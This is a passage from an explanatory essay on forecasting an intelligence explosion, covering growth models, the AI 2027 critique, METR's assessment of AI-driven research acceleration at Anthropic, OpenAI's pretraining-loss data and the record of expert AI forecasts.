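If computing power stays fixed, the coefficient on the A term is constant, and the outcome depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. If the exponent is above 1, which means λ is larger than β, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If the exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.

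Suppose the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so if λ is larger than β by 0.39, every doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The second takes 3.4 months, the third takes 2.6, and infinitely many fit into 19 months. If λ is smaller than β by 0.39, the second doubling takes 5.9 months, the third takes 7.7, and there is no explosion. But A would still be 64 times its original level after five years, which would be hard for most institutions to cope with.

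Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the same computing power runs more copies of the AI but each copy is as clever as before. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. However, the calculation assumes that AI already does all of the research, which favours an explosion.

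### Estimating the returns to research

Economists can learn something about λ and β from periods when people did the research. In the standard equation, the growth rate of technology is δ × L^λ / A^β. If that rate stays constant while L and A both grow, L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so A doubles λ/β times each time L doubles. Researchers call this ratio r. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the resulting rule that if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, there will be an explosion once better algorithms supply those inputs.

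*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is the usual source for the claim that ideas are becoming harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied a wide range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while each researcher achieved much less. Their best-known example is computer chips, which Thorstad also used in his argument against Bostrom.

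The eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind each doubling of chip density is only about four doublings of effort. In roughly the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so r is nearly 5. Ideas about chips became harder to find, but by the rule this happened far too slowly to prevent an explosion if chips had been doing the research themselves. This value of r is probably too high, because it counts all of the progress as the result of research, including any that came from bigger factories and budgets.

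Bloom's finding is also disputed. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study in which Fort and co-authors examined more than four decades of data on individual firms and found that the firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per research dollar. Their data include patents, though, and a firm can file more patents without making faster progress.

Estimates for AI software are based on a much shorter record. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether automating AI research would cause an explosion through software alone. They also co-authored a September 2026 working paper with Alan Chan and others. Li and colleagues quote its central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values give the exponent of 1.39 used in the 19-month example, and r is also about 1.39. Chan and colleagues stress that r is uncertain, and one estimate they cite has a 90% range from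 0.73 to 2.09.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since the theory, as Ord presents it, assumes that λ is at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the exponent would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. But past growth rates determine only the ratio r = λ/β. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the exponent 1.28, so the curve would still reach infinity, but later.

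The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in November 2026. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they found AI progress had accelerated, but each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Chan and colleagues' β is also well above 0, so their results conflict less directly with Garicano and Imas's than they seem to. To rule out an explosion, Garicano and Imas would have to show that β is larger than λ.

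*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that AI can do all of the research. It separates how many research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them, and shows that a software explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because research is still held up by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so better data on that rate would make the forecast much more precise.

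Cheryl Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models AI progress as a network of loops and calculates the strength of each loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose AI that is 1% better produces 0.8% more research, and 1% more research makes AI 0.9% better. A 1% gain then leads to a further gain of 0.72%, then 0.52%, and the gains die out because the loop's strength, 0.72, is below 1. In a rough calculation with existing data, Wu finds that the real loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), is more pessimistic and calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

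Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates cover different situations. Wu's result applies to today's feedback loops, in which people still do part of the work, while Chan and colleagues consider what happens after full automation. But the estimates for full automation also fall on both sides of the threshold, and past data can't easily show which are right. AI companies were hiring researchers and buying computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from each. If progress came mostly from running more experiments, adding millions of AI researchers without adding computers would achieve much less than r suggests.

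Epoch AI adds another unknown, the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel. If there is a firm limit, L stops rising once the AI workforce reaches it. The exponent then drops from 1+λ−β to 1−β, which is below 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find.

### The time each round takes

The standard equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. Ord's paper, published in August 2026, drops that assumption. A person or an AI has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work, which together take one generation time.

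Suppose each round of AI improvement takes at least three months. At most sixteen rounds can then finish within four years, and each adds a finite amount to AI's ability, so the total after four years is finite. The same reasoning works for any date and any minimum time greater than zero, so the curve of AI's ability can't have a vertical asymptote, no matter how much AI gains in each round.

If AI improves in rounds of fixed length, its ability stays finite but can still grow faster than any exponential. For example, if ability starts at 2 and is squared every three months, it rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first year and reaches about 10⁷⁷ by the end of the second. In the continuous version, where ability A grows at a rate proportional to A², it would reach infinity in a finite time.

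In Ray Solomonoff's milder example, computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months. If no doubling can take less than three months, the fourth takes three months, and so does every later one.

| Year | Doubling every two years throughout | Halving times, no minimum | Halving times, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 3 | 2.8× | 4× | 4× |
| 3.5 | 3.4× | 8× | 8× |
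| 3.75 | 3.7× | 16× | 16× |
| 4 | 4× | Infinite | 32× |
| 5 | 5.7× | | 512× |
| 6 | 8× | | 8,192× |

In the version with a minimum, computer speed follows an ordinary exponential from year 3.75 onwards, doubling every three months. By year 6, computers are still about a thousand times faster than they would have been at the original pace.

For AI's ability to reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds of improvement have to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into that time. Ord proves that the only other requirement is that ability keeps growing without limit, and the gains can be tiny. If the first round takes a year and the nth takes 1/n of a year, the total time has no limit, so there is no asymptote even if every round brings an astronomical gain. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year instead, the total is about a hundred years, and AI's ability would reach infinity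 by then even if the nth round added only 1/n to it. The process without the asymptote would be more alarming for people alive today, because it would bring an astronomical gain after the first year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model with better methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson had considered AI that keeps shortening its own training time, but they did not suggest that this could go on forever.

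Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start as an exponential at human speed. As AI took over more of the research and shortened the rounds, the growth rate would climb, until progress settled into a much faster exponential at machine speed. Eventually ability would level off. Even if monthly growth rose by ten percentage points every month during the second phase, from 10% to 20% to 30%, ability would never reach infinity, though somebody watching the curve might conclude that it was heading there.

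Li and colleagues reach a similar result by assuming instead that new AI software takes a fixed time to deploy, while researchers always have to improve on the latest version. Any fixed delay then prevents the curve from reaching infinity. With a three-month delay and the estimates of Chan and colleagues, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months.

### Adding chance

In a paper published in October 2026, Li and colleagues mainly study how well anyone could predict the date of an explosion if they already knew the right equation and all its parameters. In their model, improvements arrive at random. Each one multiplies AI's ability by a fixed factor, and the next tends to arrive sooner as AI gets better. An explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only the date.

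Its effect on the date depends on whether progress consists of many small improvements or a few big ones. Li and colleagues work through four sizes of improvement as illustrations, not forecasts, using the estimates of Chan and colleagues and a starting growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement multiplies ability by | Average time to infinity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
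|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost 0 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If an intelligence explosion consists of many small improvements, variations in how long each one takes average out, so the explosion's timing is fairly predictable. If each improvement doubles AI's ability, a single slow one can delay the explosion by months. In that case, even a forecaster who knows the model's equation perfectly can't say whether the explosion will take ten months or thirty. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, because it isn't clear what should count as one improvement.

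The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the explosion approaches. For improvements that double AI's ability, the average time remaining is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. The range shrinks in months only because the doublings get shorter. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready would have to begin while a doubling takes at least 5.6 months. In this illustration, a doubling takes 4.5 months at the outset, so even a government that began immediately would have less than a 95% chance of being ready.

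Uncertainty about r contributes much more to uncertainty about the date than random variation does. Li and colleagues assumed one plausible probability distribution over the range of 0.73 to 2.09, which gave a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long delays come from values of r only slightly above 1, for which growth stays almost exponential for a long time.

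They also calculated how long it would take to notice that an explosion had begun. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how much faster improvements would come in an explosion. The observer only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

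| Each improvement multiplies ability by | Improvements needed | Average time needed | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

In the last row the observer has about nine days left. Real observers would do worse, since they see product releases and incomplete records instead of every improvement. They also don't know how strong the acceleration would be, and no fixed amount of data can reliably detect an acceleration that might be arbitrarily weak. Evidence from outside the model could help, such as direct measurements of how much research AI is doing.

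The same equation can show what happens if AI companies divert some of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Diverting half of them permanently would make the explosion take about 2.6 times as long but wouldn't prevent it. To slow the explosion to exponential growth, the share diverted would have to rise as AI becomes more capable, reaching 47% when AI is ten times as capable as now and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

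### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The best-known attempt to turn this kind of modelling into dates is the work behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, supported it with a computer model of when AI could replace a company's best programmers. The simplest version of the model took METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and extrapolated it until it was long enough for AI to replace them.

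The authors gave about equal weight to two main shapes for the extended curve, an exponential and one in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Later in 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique that concentrated on the second curve.

The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, by the same arithmetic as Solomonoff's example. This total doesn't depend on how long a task AI can do today, or on how long a task it must be able to do to replace programmers. As titotal pointed out, AI could start from tasks lasting a nanosecond and need to reach tasks lasting a trillion years, and the curve would still get there within 45 months. One reader made a similar change to the full model, moving the starting point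 from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, but the most likely date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The choice of curve largely determined the result, and the original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

The data couldn't justify that choice. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached infinity and the other had reached tasks lasting a few months. titotal also extended the model's assumed speed-up from AI assistance back in time. This implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the model's authors had guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

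Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, checked the critique for errors before it came out. He disagreed with titotal about method but accepted several of the points and added a margin of error to the 10% figure. Lifland and his co-authors also replied that they preferred a second version of the model, in which the shape of the curve matters less. titotal answered that this version still used the same curves for one stage and relied on direct guesses for most of the other stages.

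The AI Futures Project released a replacement, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. The group still favours an accelerating curve, on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must eventually go to infinity. Ord's analysis makes an infinite time horizon seem less strange but also less important, because it would mean only that AI never fails at this kind of task. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. The group's argument also doesn't show that the acceleration has to begin soon, which the forecast depended on. Users can choose an exponential curve instead, and with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, that change alone delays the predicted full automation of coding by five years.

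The new model has three stages.

1. AI automates coding. The model extends the time horizon as before, but lets progress slow down if computing power or the number of researchers grows more slowly, and speed up as AI helps with research.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher.
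3. AI does all of the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, or until progress fizzles out and has to wait for more computing power.

Research taste matters most in the third stage. Faster coding helps less and less, because a company's computers can run only a limited number of experiments, whereas better taste means learning more from each one. Improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Whether they do depends on how much more the best human researchers learn from an experiment than typical ones do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. With the model's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

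This is the same kind of threshold as r = 1, but it applies to a different quantity. Tadepalli (49%) and Li and colleagues (74%) address slightly different questions, but none of the three figures would justify much confidence either way.

While building the new model, the authors found that the old one had left out diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, which means setting β to 0 in the standard equation. It also left out the computing power needed to run experiments, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Corrections like these moved the authors' forecast dates more than new evidence from 2025 did. They say that only some of the new model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the new model less on take-off speed than on timelines,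 and thinks disputes about how to model take-off matter more for now than better parameter estimates.

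## Evidence from inside AI companies

A forecaster with no past cases to study can still take measurements once a process has started. In Chicago, Enrico Fermi used readings from his half-built nuclear pile to predict the layer at which it would go critical. AI companies hold comparable records of their own research, and in November 2026 one set from Anthropic and one from OpenAI became partly public. If an intelligence explosion is beginning, these records are the nearest available equivalent to data on its early stage.

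### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let staff from the evaluator METR examine its research. METR published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it soon.

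Anthropic gave the outside reviewers more access than outsiders usually get. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training methods had become, the computing power used in different parts of training, and which staff were responsible for which advances. The reviewers also saw how much code people were writing and how much the company spent on running AI agents, and they interviewed about fifteen key employees. Anthropic held back a few things it considered too sensitive.

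The main result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built to put many tests on a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After also considering other evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its evaluators said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

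They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of computing power was still growing every year but no faster than before. Smith quotes their guess that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Taken literally, 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 means that AI alone would account for an acceleration of about 1.7.

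People were still running the research. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, though the evaluators saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without a machine that designs machines better than any person does, which is the starting point of I. J. Good's argument.

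### How much outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to do this and METR to disclose it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret some of the data, and that METR thinks the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

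METR has at least been willing to contradict Anthropic. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The evaluators also thought that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies let it use their models for free.

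The figure of 1.9 also depends on which models the calculation includes. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher one by adding models that the company had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. That reading would be much less alarming, and the evidence against it comes mostly from a few models that outsiders can't test.

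Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the index used. In April 2026 Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, starting around when developers began training models to reason step by step. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, rose linearly throughout. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of task. METR warned that Anthropic's index favours tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

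### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup with a three-step calculation. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

1. She treats AI capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If they used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.
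2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra computing power for experiments, labour must speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help just to maintain it, which brings her to about 10.

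Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that researchers do everything, including reading and talking, ten times as fast, so each gets ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help much more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would duplicate work and need managing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". It judged in April 2026 that even a fourfold acceleration at Anthropic was very unlikely.

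Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The table applies her first two steps to several values of the overall speed-up, assuming that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth. METR said that values of 1.3 and 3 would not surprise it, and 1.7 is roughly what remains of 1.9 if AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
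|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 5.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

The second step is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Making algorithms improve three times as fast takes a 5-fold speed-up in labour if labour matters twice as much as experiments, but a 27-fold speed-up if it matters half as much. The direction of Cotra's argument is much more reliable than the number, because labour has to speed up by more than overall progress does whenever computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

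Her calculation, often taken as a reason to expect an explosion, also shows that progress speeds up much less than the researchers do. On her assumptions, making every researcher ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress. Because experiments would still limit the work, even a hundredfold speed-up in labour would make algorithms improve ten times as fast at first, and less after that as the easy ideas ran out.

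### What staff think, and a trial that found them wrong

The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Cotra notes that the answers closely match her estimate. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly on Slack and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

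There is good reason to distrust self-reports like these. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%, according to an update on the trial (METR, 2026).

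The developers were off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 divided by 0.8). Dividing Anthropic's 12 by the same factor would still leave 8, so the trial doesn't show that the true gain is small. But there is no reason to think the error would be the same size for such different tools and claims. The trial does show that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, even right after doing the work.

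METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but considers the data unreliable. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helps those developers most, so the trial probably underestimates its benefit.

Other measurements don't settle the matter. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median estimates were that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both could be right, but the self-reports are again more optimistic.

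Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect on research as a whole, accounting for coding being only part of the job. He found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

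### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's records instead track pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a small piece of text, across an enormous collection of documents. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. On November 22, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. OpenAI's models began solving major open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

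OpenAI's plot of its models' losses shows a steep acceleration in 2026, but this is weaker evidence about the feedback loop than METR's findings at Anthropic, partly because the acceleration follows a very slow period. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over those years, but mostly through post-training and learning to reason in steps, which this measure doesn't capture. After such a flat stretch, almost any progress in pretraining would look like a steep acceleration, whatever caused it.

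OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. This is nearly the opposite of METR's guess about Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or OpenAI and METR may have drawn the line between research and automation in different places. A steep curve is not enough to show that AI is improving AI, because ordinary research can also produce one.

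Measurement error may partly explain the shape of the curve. Ord has raised this possibility, and thezvi doubts it but acknowledges that OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of text. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could make older and later figures hard to compare.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not give a date for a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and it doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, where it expects the next important ones. No one knows how low loss can go, since some of what people write is unpredictable. The loss curve will flatten as models approach that limit, but OpenAI expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger leap in intelligence, so people could mistake a plateau in loss for a plateau in ability.

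### Naam's objections after November

In September, Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not close, citing as one reason that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. The November data contradict that claim, but outsiders could hardly have known this at the time, because the clearest evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released.

Naam also expected that faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which partly answers this objection. But that compute was still growing, and the published findings don't show what would have happened if that growth had stopped.

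His evidence about autonomy has held up better. Naam cites OpenAI's records of real research tasks inside the company, where its models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks at which they succeeded 80% of the time took a person about 15 minutes, and the July result was no better than the result for the first seven months of the year as a whole. Benchmark scores suggested a task length of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. In Anthropic's figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's later data, with the length of these real tasks growing much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied.

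This is a strong argument against expecting AI to take over all research very soon, but a weak one against acceleration. Suppose a researcher has a hundred tasks that take 15 minutes each, or 25 hours of work. AI attempts them all and completes 80 correctly. If the researcher spends a minute checking each task and redoes the other 20, the work takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. That is almost four times as fast, even though all of AI's work has to be checked. The gain would be smaller if checking took longer or if the most important tasks were long.

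The gap between benchmarks and real work is also a problem for METR's result, because AECI is made up of benchmarks. If AI's usefulness in research has grown more slowly than its scores, then 1.9 overstates the speedup in the part of AI progress that feeds back into research.

Naam's argument from diminishing returns still holds, and Cotra's third step also relies on the fact that ideas get harder to find. No one has really tested Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR measured the speed of progress, not how much further progress each gain produces.

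### Will the speed-up compound?

thezvi recounts that the METR report led many people to reconsider their timelines. Cotra also thinks the report shows that Anthropic has passed the threshold its own safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration. That threshold concerns the present pace, whereas predicting an earlier explosion requires judging whether the pace will keep rising.

AI is very probably helping to build better AI at Anthropic, so recursive self-improvement is under way there in the broad sense, but this doesn't settle how fast AI will improve in the future. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before. When people did all the research, hiring 40% more of them each year was enough for one doubling a year. At two doublings a year, the work needed for each doubling grows 1.96-fold annually (1.4 × 1.4). Hiring still provides only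 a factor of 1.4, so AI has to multiply what people get done by a further 1.4 every year just to maintain the doubled pace.

If AI's contribution grows faster than that, progress keeps accelerating. If it grows at exactly that rate, progress levels off at twice the old pace. If AI stops getting more useful to researchers, because their experiments need more computing power or because the remaining work needs human judgement, progress gradually slows to its old pace. Any of these could follow a year in which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before.

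Some of the evidence favours compounding. METR thought AI's part in the acceleration had grown, and it saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. The productivity reported by Anthropic's staff doubled within months, which would be far more than enough for compounding if the reports were accurate. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge the evidence most relevant to what happens next.

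Progress could also change too suddenly for past measurements to help much. OpenAI thinks pretraining research could conceivably produce a sudden run of advances in 2027 like the one in mathematics, and Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel making a similar comparison for AI research in general. OpenAI concedes that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but adds that AI researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

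Repeating METR's assessment would help if the change is gradual, but probably not quickly. Suppose the evaluators repeated it in October 2027 with the same proportional margin of error. If they found progress running at 2.5 times the old rate, the 95% interval would be about 2.0 to 3.7. That overlaps heavily with this year's interval, so they couldn't confidently tell a rising pace from a steady one. If they found 4 times the old rate, the interval would start at about 3.2 and the rise would be clear, but by then Anthropic would have made as much further progress as it would in four years at the old pace.

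## The record of expert forecasts

Turning measurements like METR's into a date still takes judgement. If experts had a good record of predicting when AI would reach a given level, that could partly make up for the missing precedent, but their skill is hard to test. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. The first intelligence explosion can happen only once, so feedback on the forecasts will come too late to improve them.

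Most surveys ask about human-level AI instead, which has the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can score forecasters on AGI before it arrives. The review, which language models drafted and the authors checked, was written for the research organisation RAND. It adds that AI researchers lack forecasting skill, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, lack knowledge of AI. Nobody has evidence about whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more here.

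### Always about twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. As Sarma and colleagues recount, forecasters tended to say it was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. The experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed.

Giving the same answer for decades isn't always a mistake. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year would say "even odds within twenty years" in 1960 and again in 2010. But that answer would reflect nothing learned in the fifty years between, so there would be little reason to ask an expert for it.

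Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get a broader range of opinion by writing in 2012 and 2013 to attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited AI authors. They asked when machines would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

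Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and 72 of those had attended the AGI conferences. The AGI attendees were more likely to reply and expected faster progress. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors. The groups differed more about take-off. The median respondent across all groups gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance that they would within thirty. The median estimate for thirty years was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most cited authors.

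Earlier polls also depended heavily on who was asked. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. In 2011, 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence gave a median estimate of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

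### Two wordings and a missing threshold

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts and are led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences to name the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. The newest round, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), came out in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024.

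| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns should be nearly the same. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation. Yet in the latest round the date for occupations is 56 years after the date for tasks, and the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because the question is when occupations *could* be automated. Many respondents probably picture a software test when they read "task" and a colleague when they read "occupation".

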